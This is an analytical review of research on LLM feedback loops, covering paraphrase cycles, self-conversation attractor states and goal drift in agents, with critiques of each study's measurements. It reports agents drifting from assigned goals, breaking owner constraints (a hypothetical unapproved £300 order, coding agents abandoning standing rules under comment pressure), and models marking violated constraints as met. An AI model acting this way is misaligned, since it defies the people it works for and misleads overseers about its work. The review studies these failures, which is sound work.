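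The researchers changed the rule during runs but didn't replace the text. In one test they chose at random among four prompts at each round, and in another they alternated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The cycle persisted in both tests, so several models seem to share the preferred wordings.

Wang and colleagues used a sampling method that favoured cycles. At each round it produced ten candidates and kept the most likely one, which is close to greedy decoding, where some cycle is inevitable. The notable result is therefore that the cycle was so short and appeared within 15 rounds. They report that the cycle also persisted at higher temperatures, although the versions then differed more from one another.

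### A cycle in wording, a fixed point in meaning

Tacheny also ran a paraphrasing loop and saw no oscillation. The difference probably comes from how the two studies measured distance. Tacheny used embeddings, whose raw similarity scores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences, and corrected the scores with a rising curve fitted to human ratings of sentence pairs. On the corrected scale, 95% of the pairs that people consider very similar score above about 0.65. Successive outputs count as a cluster if each is similar enough to the one before and none is too far from the cluster's centre. Tacheny calls that centre an attractor, but the definition doesn't require testing whether the loop reaches it from a different starting text or returns to it after a disturbance.

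By this measure, the paraphrasing loop settled into a cluster that tightened over time, while a loop in which the same model was told to negate its last output never settled. The loops differed only in their instruction, so convergence depends on the instruction as well as the model.

"Serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection" differ greatly in characters but mean nearly the same thing, so a cycle between them would look like a fixed point under Tacheny's embedding-based measure. Kaplanski also used embeddings but checked whether texts two steps apart were closer than consecutive ones, and classed a paraphrasing loop on gpt-4o-mini as oscillating. For the shop's customers, the candle description would have reached a fixed point, but a program that alerts the owner whenever the text changes would send an alert every night.

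### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested convergence more directly. They passed a text along a chain of 50 model calls, each of which saw only the previous output. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The 20 human-written starting texts varied widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and each chain ran five times. The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B.

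For each property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

```
final value = I + s · initial value
```

The attractor's position is the fixed point of this line, I/(1 − s), and a slope s close to zero means strong attraction. For example, if positivity runs from −1 to 1, with I = 0.6 and s = 0.25, the attractor is at 0.8. A text that starts at 0.8 stays there, while one that starts at −1 ends at 0.35.

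If each step has the same loop gain a, the slope is s = a⁵⁰. A gain of 0.98 gives a slope of 0.36 and a gain of 0.9 gives 0.005, so a chain of this length can reveal even slow convergence.

Attraction was stronger when the instruction left more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. So an agent that writes new product descriptions "inspired by" the old ones is more likely to drift towards the model's usual tone than one that only rephrases them. The distribution of a property after many steps often differed significantly from its distribution after one, so the first rewrite doesn't account for all of the change. Because the chains used a replacing rule, their convergence from varied starting texts suggests that they would also recover if someone swapped in a different text.

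These attractors are values of a single property, though, and two texts can be equally positive but have nothing else in common. A straight line also can't represent more than one attractor. For example, suppose a property ranges from 0 to 1, and every chain that starts below 0.5 ends at 0.1 while every other chain ends at 0.9. If the starts are spread evenly over the range, the fitted slope is 1.2, which looks like divergence even though both attractors are as strong as possible.

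### Seven models debate twenty topics

In conversation, each model's output becomes part of another model's input. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models hold 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos and school uniforms. They gave one model reasons to support the proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. Some debates paired a model with itself (self-play), and others paired two different models. Most of the models were small or fast, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for 10 turns.

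The models' self-play debates began similarly but moved towards different regions of embedding space. Ko and Geiping used the silhouette score to compare how well the final messages grouped by model and by topic. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. It was 0.066 for grouping by model and −0.032 for grouping by topic, and they concluded that the end state depends more on the model than on the topic.

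That comparison favours grouping by model over grouping by topic, because the researchers first subtracted each topic's average embedding from every message on that topic. This removed the average differences between topics, so the final messages could hardly group by topic. Even the grouping by model is weak, at 0.066.

Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, which they interpret as evidence of distinct basins. The score can't be anything else. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of the first model's own messages, which works out as

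```
score = 1 + (rival's average squared distance from the model's centre) / (model's own spread)
```

Only the second term is informative. It was below 1 for four of the eight models in self-play: Nemotron (0.50), Grok 4.1 (0.55), GPT-4.1 nano (0.81) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.84). For each of these four, Gemini 2.5 Flash's final messages were on average closer to the model's centre than the model's own final messages were.

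If debates on different topics converge, the spread between them should shrink. It shrank for three models, with the largest drop, 40%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It grew for the other five, by 31% for GPT-4.1 nano and by 159% for Claude Opus 4.5. The first-turn spread is identical for six of the models, presumably because it comes from the scripted opening, so these figures partly compare scripted text with model-written text. Even so, they don't show that debates on different topics converge for most models.

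The evidence that each model has a characteristic style is better. The models still moved to separate regions when they had no sides to defend, and a few settings that Ko and Geiping repeated three times ended in similar places. Tone also converged, although the debaters had been given opposing views. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored agreement with the previous speaker on a scale from −1 to 1, and the score rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last.

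In a debate between different models, each model acts as a constant disturbance on the other. In the scalar loop, a constant disturbance moves the resting value less when the gain is low. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own self-play end state towards its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano 67%. These results rank the models by how easily a partner shifts them, but they can't show whether a model would return to its own end state without that partner. Testing this would require replacing the partner halfway through with a copy of the model being tested.

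### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known candidate for an attractor comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's tests of the model. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other and gave them open-ended instructions, for example that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations featured cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it emerged without intentional training.

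The open-ended conversations began in much the same way, so they are weak evidence of convergence from different starts. Automated safety tests are a harder test because they gave the model specific tasks and roles. About 13% of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, including one in which the model had been planning a criminal network. If the chance of entering the state were constant from turn to turn, half of such interactions would reach it within about 250 turns. That is a large extrapolation, but it illustrates how a state that is rare in short tests could become common in long runs.

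The length of the conversation depended on whether the experimenters let the copies end it. When they could, the copies stopped after about seven turns, usually after they had discussed philosophy and expressed thanks but before anything mystical appeared. The card describes no test that pushes a conversation out of the blissful state to see whether it returns.

Later Claude models behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models:

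| Model | Most common topic | Notable end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness (35%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emoji (65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether they were performing (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

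The bliss state no longer appears in the 4.5 and later models. The 35% for Claude Opus 4 is much lower than the earlier 90 to 100%, probably because the two figures measure different things. Perhaps nearly every conversation touched on consciousness, but only about a third had it as their main topic.

### Amplified bias or trained character?

One explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the effect compounds. Jake Eaton, interviewing Anthropic's Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, likewise described the state as resulting from "some sort of feedback loop". The scalar loop shows how this could produce an extreme result even if the loop is stable. With a gain of 0.95 and a constant bias of 0.1, x settles at 2, which is 20 times the bias. Starting from zero, it reaches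 only 0.6 after 7 turns and about 1.6 after 30, so a conversation that stops after seven turns would show little of the effect.

Amplification explains how a slight tendency grows, but Claude presumably has many slight tendencies, and amplification doesn't predict which of them will dominate. Not every tendency grows, either. When Ko and Geiping's models discussed a topic without assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

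The other explanation is the character that training gives the model. According to Ko and Geiping, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that training only partly specifies the "assistant" character, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. Without a human partner, the model might settle into whichever version of that character its training reinforced most. This fits the finding that themes vary between models in the same experiment. It also fits the behavior of Claude Haiku 4.5, which talked about the conversation itself in half of its open-ended chats and, in Ko and Geiping's debates, did this far more than any other model.

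But this explanation could be made to fit almost any end state after the fact, including bliss, emoji or circular talk. A stronger version would predict the end state from a model's first replies before the conversation was run. The explanation also doesn't cover why the change takes so many turns, or why models with different favourite topics all ended by exchanging single emoji. That ending may have more to do with two polite models having nothing left to discuss and no way to end the conversation.

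Both explanations could be true, since the model's character could bias it towards bliss and the conversation could amplify that bias. To separate them, an experimenter could replace one copy with a script of neutral remarks. If the remaining copy still drifted towards bliss, the effect wouldn't depend on a partner that amplifies it. The model's own earlier messages could still amplify the drift, though, because it would still be reading them.

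### Pushing a settled loop

Kaplanski's experiments on gpt-4o-mini come closest to a proper test of recovery. In the main experiment, the model continued its own text for 30 steps, with each output appended to the context and only the last 12,000 characters kept. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage from late in another run, so that it read like something the loop might have produced. Kaplanski then grouped the runs into 12 clusters using embeddings of the last 4,000 characters of context. There were 200 runs for each passage length, and each was paired with a matching run that had no insertion.

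| Inserted tokens | Ended in a different cluster from twin | Excess over undisturbed twins (points) | Changed cluster at once and stayed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

When about 40 tokens, or two sentences, were inserted, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from their twins. Without an insertion, twins still ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, so the inserted text accounted for only about 15 percentage points. An evaluation without this baseline would attribute to the insertion what is mostly ordinary randomness. The 40-token estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families of prompts.

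Twin runs, which start from the same text, agreed about 65% of the time. This baseline is hard to interpret as evidence of an attractor. The twins could agree because the loop preserves features of the starting text, or because most runs fall into a few clusters.

Text that didn't resemble the loop's own output had little effect. When Kaplanski inserted off-topic encyclopedia-style passages, only 22 to 26% of runs differed from their twins, no more than the usual rate of disagreement. Text that did resemble the loop's output disturbed it much more, and the agent's own plausible mistakes are of this kind.

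At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved to other clusters. Only 19% returned, which is low for an attractor. But undisturbed runs may also change cluster between steps 15 and 30, and a fair return rate would have to account for that. Kaplanski elsewhere reports that 36% of all runs moved immediately and ended outside their original cluster. The counts imply 28%, and 36% can't be right if only 34.5% of runs moved immediately.

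The results also depend on the clustering. At 400 tokens, the share of runs that moved and stayed was 10% with four clusters, 16% with twelve, and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically.

### Recovery depends on what the loop keeps

Kaplanski repeated the experiment without the 12,000-character limit, so the model could see everything since the start. With 400 inserted tokens, about half of the runs moved immediately and ended outside their original cluster. With 1,500 tokens, 75 to 80% did. By a stricter measure, the share of runs that stayed in the particular cluster the insertion led to was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. The dip at 2,000 tokens mostly disappeared when Kaplanski let the runs continue for another 50 steps, so it was probably an effect of stopping at step 30.

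With limited history, the inserted text dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. Without the limit, it stayed in the context until the end of the run, so the disturbance never ended. A run that fails to return under those conditions may be responding to text still in its context, which doesn't show that it has settled into a second basin of attraction. Only the loop with limited history tests whether a run recovers after a disturbance ends.

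Forgetting is a crude form of damping because it removes whatever pushed the loop, whether or not the push was in the right direction. Kaplanski points out that a loop that forgets disturbances is also harder to correct once it has drifted. The owner's correction drops out of a short history just as a misleading message would.

In a conversation between a curious user and a helpful agent, both played by the model, 62% of runs ended differently after 5 tokens of off-topic text were inserted. The rate was similar for longer insertions, at 70% for 20 tokens and 58% for 400. Kaplanski interprets this as fragility. But the rate would also be flat if undisturbed dialogues already diverged about that often, in which case the inserted text had almost no effect.

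Kaplanski uses a separate checklist of four criteria for "attractor-like" loops: the run's final cluster is predictable, texts recur or stay put more than in comparison runs, this holds under other embeddings, and the loop contracts, collapses or comes back. The comparison runs include shuffled runs and runs without feedback, a stronger baseline than most of the other studies have. Loops that continued, paraphrased, or summarised and negated a text met at least three of the four criteria. None of the criteria requires runs from different starts to converge, so a loop can qualify without passing the convergence test.

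These results come from one author and one small model, with a partial repeat on gpt-4.1-nano from the same company. The loops had no tools and no task. The percentages probably won't carry over to a current coding agent, but the design would. An experimenter would run undisturbed twins for comparison, insert something plausible into the other runs, and measure recovery only after the insertion has left the context.

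### Variety within a run and between runs

Mode collapse in a closed loop can mean that one run loses variety over time or that separate runs become alike. Either can happen without the other. One shop's agent might end up describing every product with the same three phrases, while another shop's agent settles on three other phrases. Alternatively, several agents might each write something new every night but all go through the same sequence of themes.

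Wang and colleagues measured variety within a run. Besides the cycle, they found that the ten candidate paraphrases at each round became more alike as the chain grew more predictable, which is fairly direct evidence that the loop narrowed the output. The search method tends to produce similar candidates anyway, but that alone wouldn't explain why they became more similar over time. Tacheny's clusters also describe single runs.

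The telephone-game experiments measure similarity between runs, but only in four properties. Ko and Geiping compared debates with each other and found that, for most models, debates on different topics grew further apart in content even as the speakers became more agreeable. Kaplanski also compared runs, using twins from the same prompt, which shows how often such runs diverge but not whether runs from different prompts converge.

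The Claude Opus 4 conversations narrowed both across runs and within them. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Within single runs, some exchanges shrank to symbols, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. However, much of the similarity between runs may have been present from the first few turns, since the copies began discussing consciousness almost immediately. Even one example in the context can be enough to narrow a model's outputs, without a long loop.

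Each kind of narrowing needs a different remedy. If a single run has lost its variety, clearing the context or adding new material may restore it. If separate runs all reach the same end state, restarting will probably lead back to it, so the developer has to change the prompt, the task or the model. Changing the model may not be enough, because the paraphrasing cycle continued even when four models took turns.

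## Goal drift: whether an agent keeps its target

The Claude conversations that ended in emoji had no task, so there was no objective to lose. Most agents have one, and a loop can settle into stable behaviour while abandoning it. An agent's target is less secure than a posted speed limit, which stays the same when a driver exceeds it, because the owner's instruction to ask before spending more than £200 is just another line of text in the context. The harness can keep that line in place, but its influence depends on how the model weighs it against the rest of the context.

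### Forgotten, outweighed or replaced

Suppose the shop agent places a £300 order without asking. It may have forgotten the limit, perhaps because a summary silently dropped it, a risk that the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes. It may still be able to quote the limit but follow the pattern of its last twenty orders, all of which went through without a question. Or it may now treat full shelves as the goal, when the owner wanted them as a means of letting customers buy what they came for.

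The order looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Restoring the missing line fixes forgetting, but repeating a line that is already in the agent's context may have no effect.

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) offers a formal way to separate some of these cases. The model keeps a written record of its constraints, and a program checks whether they can all be met at once and whether the latest answer meets them. An agent whose record contradicts itself has lost its target, while an agent whose answer violates a consistent record still has the target but isn't following it. A monitor that inspects only the record will miss the second failure. Neither check catches a constraint that is missing from the record, so finding one requires comparing the record with the owner's original list.

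### Fading system prompts in older models

A system prompt is text that a developer puts at the start of the context to set the model's behaviour. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a model converse for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To score a round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and checked the answer with a short program. In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its prompt as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. The researchers also found drift in gpt-3.5-turbo-16k.

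One suspected cause of drift is that the prompt loses attention as the conversation grows. A model's attention weights over earlier tokens add up to 1, so new text can take weight away from the prompt. In LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share would have fallen steadily with length. The other speaker's text therefore seems to draw more attention away from the prompt than the model's own text does. But the plotted data come from a single attention head, and they show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it fell together.

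Li and colleagues then raised the system prompt's share of attention directly. Their method, split-softmax, replaces a share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, so at k = 0.5 a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before user messages, using settings that reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by about the same amount. Split-softmax worked better early in a 16-turn conversation and repetition worked better later, although repetition used much of the context window.

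### Constraints that models recall and still break

Forgetting explains much less of the drift in newer models. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, a simulated user asked for a more novel proposal, a stronger design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the brief. The conversations filled at most 6.3% of the context window, and every restatement that wasn't cut off by an output limit was at least 80% accurate.

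Many proposals still broke or stretched the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs that restated the brief correctly but didn't fully comply with it was 7.9% for GPT-5.4, 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5.4 was a stricter judge, and its figures ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the failures Opus found were stretched constraints rather than outright violations, so the percentages depend heavily on how strictly a judge reads the constraints. The finding that pressure increases violations is more secure. Human raters found violations in 7.7% of proposals written in one turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

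The models were also poor at detecting when they had broken a constraint. The five commercial models listed 229 of their broken constraints in their final checklists and marked 223 of them as met.

Restating the brief helped some models. When Kruthof had the models do this after turns 2 and 4, the failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's result is what we would expect if it still had the constraints but gave more weight to the latest request. Some departures from the brief may be reasonable, since users do change their minds, but the models almost never reported them.

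### Profit against emissions

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading simulation in which an agent manages a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt assigns the agent one of two goals, profit or low emissions. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives news, a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it can look up each company's emissions before it trades. The fast-growing companies are also the heavy emitters, so no purchase serves both goals.

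A baseline run had no pressure. In the pressure setting, the agent traded for 30 steps while it received critical news articles, emails from unhappy stakeholders and unrelated technical questions. If it strayed, it received articles praising the new direction. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

In the goal-switching setting, the researchers prompted the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, and then to minimise emissions. The profit phase was explicitly a means to the final goal. It lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and the 64-step phases averaged about 91,000 tokens. The researchers scored the ten steps after the profit phase. A fourth setting added pressure during the ten scored steps.

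They scored drift through action as

```
share of budget invested in line with the goal, baseline run
  − the same share, test run
```

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, again compared with the baseline. Negative values count as zero in both scores, so random variation between runs can add a little apparent drift. If the true difference were zero and the measured difference varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be 0.04.

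The four models, all from 2024, ranked very differently in the two settings. The pressure column is for agents told to maximise profit with a plain prompt, and the switching column is for a more emphatic prompt:

| Model | Drift through action after 30 steps of pressure | Goal switching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | none through action in 240 runs, very little through inaction |
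| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | substantial, rising with the length of the profit phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5–0.6 | near zero through action without pressure, rising through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5–0.6 | substantial after 16 steps, even without pressure |

When the goal was low emissions, the plain prompt gave scores of 0.25 to 0.37 under pressure. The emphatic prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", nearly eliminated drift under pressure. Much of that drift may therefore have come from how the agent interpreted a vague goal. A fund manager told only to maximise profit might reasonably consider the views of the fund's stakeholders too.

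Goal switching is harder because the agent has to stop what it was doing. After the switch, the models were better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones.

### Copying, length or a new goal?

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for drift by changing the context. To test whether distance from the system prompt causes it, they replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift under pressure was much lower than after a real profit phase, so distance explains little of the effect. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction.

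To test whether agents drift by copying their earlier behavior, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and they concluded that agents match patterns in their context. But an agent that copies nonsense can't trade at all, and the scoring counts this as drift. The researchers also measured how closely the rise in drift with phase length matched the rise in the original runs. Two curves that both rise will correlate anyway, and with only five phase lengths, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Only one of the six correlations they could calculate was that high.

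A test in the appendix gives better evidence. The researchers emptied the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then stopped increasing with the length of the phase, so the effect came from the history in the context, not from the more complicated portfolio. When the researchers had models continue each other's runs, GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than after its own, and Sonnet drifted through action for the first time after GPT-4o mini's history. Most of these differences weren't significant.

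The formula for self-conditioning can describe this if wrong trades take the place of errors:

```
share of wrong trades now = p + k · (share of wrong trades so far)
```

Here p is the pull of outside pressure on an agent with a clean history, and k measures copying. For k below 1, drift settles at p/(1 − k). If p is zero, drift settles at zero, so copying alone doesn't create lasting drift, but it can make the return extremely slow. With p = 0 and k = 0.5, suppose an agent starts the final phase with 50% wrong trades. Ten steps later, the share is 21% if the profit phase lasted 2 steps. If the profit phase lasted 64 steps, the share is still 47%, and it would take about 6,300 steps to fall to 5%. Such a slow return can't be distinguished from permanent drift in a ten-step test.

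An agent that copies its past actions also behaves much like one that has replaced its goal with a means to it. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agents to state their goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini usually did when switching was combined with pressure. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent described both phases correctly, including the order to ignore growth potential in the second, and then said it was in "a pure performance maximization mode". It had clearly not forgotten the instruction, but it is less clear whether it had adopted profit as its goal or was describing its own recent trades. A useful test would be to offer the agent a way of making money that has no precedent in its history. The agent should take the offer if it had adopted profit as its goal, but it would have nothing to copy if it was only repeating past actions.

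*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a simpler example of confusion over means. An agent in a grid world reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour.

### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking. It scored the current portfolio instead of a running total, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of zero. Over 30 steps of pressure, these newer models showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o-mini still drifted.

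The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had it continue the run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Gemini model generally drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to zero drift.

The copying formula explains how a model can be steady in one test and weak in the other. If the model resists the emails, p is close to zero and a clean history stays clean whatever the value of k, so only a test that starts with a bad history can reveal k. An owner who tests the shop agent from a fresh start therefore learns little about how it will behave after taking over another agent's notes.

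In the goal-switching version, GPT-4o-mini completed a 32-step first phase and ten further steps before the handover. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift in the next ten steps. Most of the other models identified the new goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the old holdings.

In one experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal instead. No message announced the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept pursuing profit, even though the only instruction in their context was now to aim for low emissions. Claude with thinking reliably switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Each model was working from its own history, so a model can keep pursuing an old goal without inheriting another model's habits.

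A model's general obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain whether it resists inherited drift. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, the two GPT-5 models always followed the latter, and Qwen3-235B came next. Yet Qwen was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The wording of the goal mattered for some models. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated explicitly that the goal covered existing holdings as well as new money.

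A handover also tests recovery, but the disturbance stays in the context, as in Kaplanski's runs without a length limit. GPT-5.1's success is therefore more informative than the other models' failure. All the pressure tests also used the same GPT-4o-mini run. In a second simulation, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue, most models recovered well, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after pressure.

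Other studies find that inherited histories also affect performance. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured a change after a single turn. DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano did better when it took over from Gemini 3. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), based on 58,000 runs of coding agents, also found that the effect depends on the direction of the switch. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), stronger models did worse with a weaker model's history than with their own, even when the earlier work was equally correct, so the habits in a history seem to matter as well as the mistakes. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes as a mechanism that the model attends to the matching positions in its earlier responses and imitates them.

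### Drift towards the model's own values

How far an agent drifts under pressure depends on which values the pressure favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and a standing rule, such as to use a cached login for speed, while comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini followed the cached-login rule at first, but by step 9 it broke the rule in all ten runs in favour of stricter security checks. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up privacy-reducing rules more readily than privacy-protecting ones, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

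In control terms, the model has a second target in its weights, and pressure works best when it pushes the agent toward that target. Some owners would be glad if an agent refused to cut corners on security, but anyone who can edit the code can exploit the same tendency by inventing a security concern.

The average violation rate may have risen over the steps because each agent became gradually more likely to break the rule, or because each switched to breaking it at a random step and never went back. If the chance of switching is 20% per step, 87% of runs will have switched by step 9, so the average would rise gradually even though each run changed abruptly.

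### An equilibrium that reminders lower

*Drift No More?* makes the most explicit claim that drift settles. It measures drift as D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the tested model and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The paper's model of bias, noise and reminders predicts that D will fluctuate around a fixed level and that reminders will lower that level.

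In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed constraints, such as using three bullet points and keeping an academic tone. The user kept asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote, and reminders of the constraints came at turns 3 and 6. In the other task, models played customers with a fixed goal in τ-bench, a simulation of shop and airline customer service, with reminders at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 scored the customers' answers from 1 to 5 for consistency with their goal and character.

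| Model playing the customer | D without reminders | D with reminders | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence stayed within a narrow range from early to late turns. Reminders reduced it by 6 to 12% and raised the scores by 16 to 27%, which is reasonable evidence that they help these older models. The paper also gives a second set of divergences, in which the values for the two Llama models are more than ten times smaller and the drop is up to 31%. It doesn't explain the discrepancy.

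### What the fitted lines can show

To support the idea of an equilibrium, the researchers fitted a line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

```
D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)
D(t+1) = a + (1 + b) · D(t)
```

The loop gain is 1 + b, and the equilibrium is −a/b. The line is stable only if b is between −2 and 0.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Loop gain | Equilibrium | Variance explained |
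|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 54% |

A negative slope can appear without a restoring force, although the paper treats it as evidence of one. If D were an independent random draw around the same average at every turn, it would be stable but would have no accumulated drift for a restoring force to remove. An unusually high value would still usually be followed by a lower one, so the fitted line would have a slope near −1 and explain about 50% of the variance. Half of the paper's fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1.

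Llama 3.1 8B with reminders falls outside the stable range, with an estimated gain of −1.44. At that gain, deviations would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, reaching 13 times their original size after seven turns. It is more likely that the estimate is very noisy than that the reminders destabilised the model. Every rank correlation in the paper's analysis is a multiple of 1/28, as it would be with seven data points, so each line seems to be fitted to the seven transitions between eight turns. With so few points, even a random walk, which has no equilibrium and a true slope of zero, tends to produce a clearly negative slope.

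The fits don't consistently show that reminders help, either. With reminders, the fitted equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7. GPT-4.1 improves, but it is also the reference model, and the paper reports that its divergence from itself is below 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with a fitted equilibrium of 1.8.

There is an error in the theory too. The paper states the bound

```
|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ · |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ) / (1 − λ)
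```

where D* is the equilibrium, λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the limit on noise and δ is the average strength of reminders. If δ exceeds ε, the last term is negative, and after enough turns the bound requires a distance to be less than zero. This is exactly the case in which the paper expects reminders to work. A steady reminder should move the equilibrium down by δ/(1 − λ) and leave the noise band around it at ε/(1 − λ). On this corrected version, even a weak reminder helps, and it doesn't have to outweigh the noise.

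A reminder at two turns out of eight isn't a steady input, though. With a gain near zero, its effect would vanish by the next turn unless the reminder's text stayed in the context and kept influencing the agent. The paper does find that divergence sometimes rises again after a reminder.

A more basic problem is that disagreement with GPT-4.1, which D measures, is only a proxy for distance from the user's goal. Both models read the same conversation, and if it pulled them away from the goal by the same amount, D would stay flat.

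### Settling or growing slowly

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that drift can slow but never reverse while the context remains, because the text from before a correction keeps influencing the model. GPT-5.1's recovery in the trading simulation contradicts this, since its drift returned to zero with all of GPT-4o-mini's bad trades still in its context.

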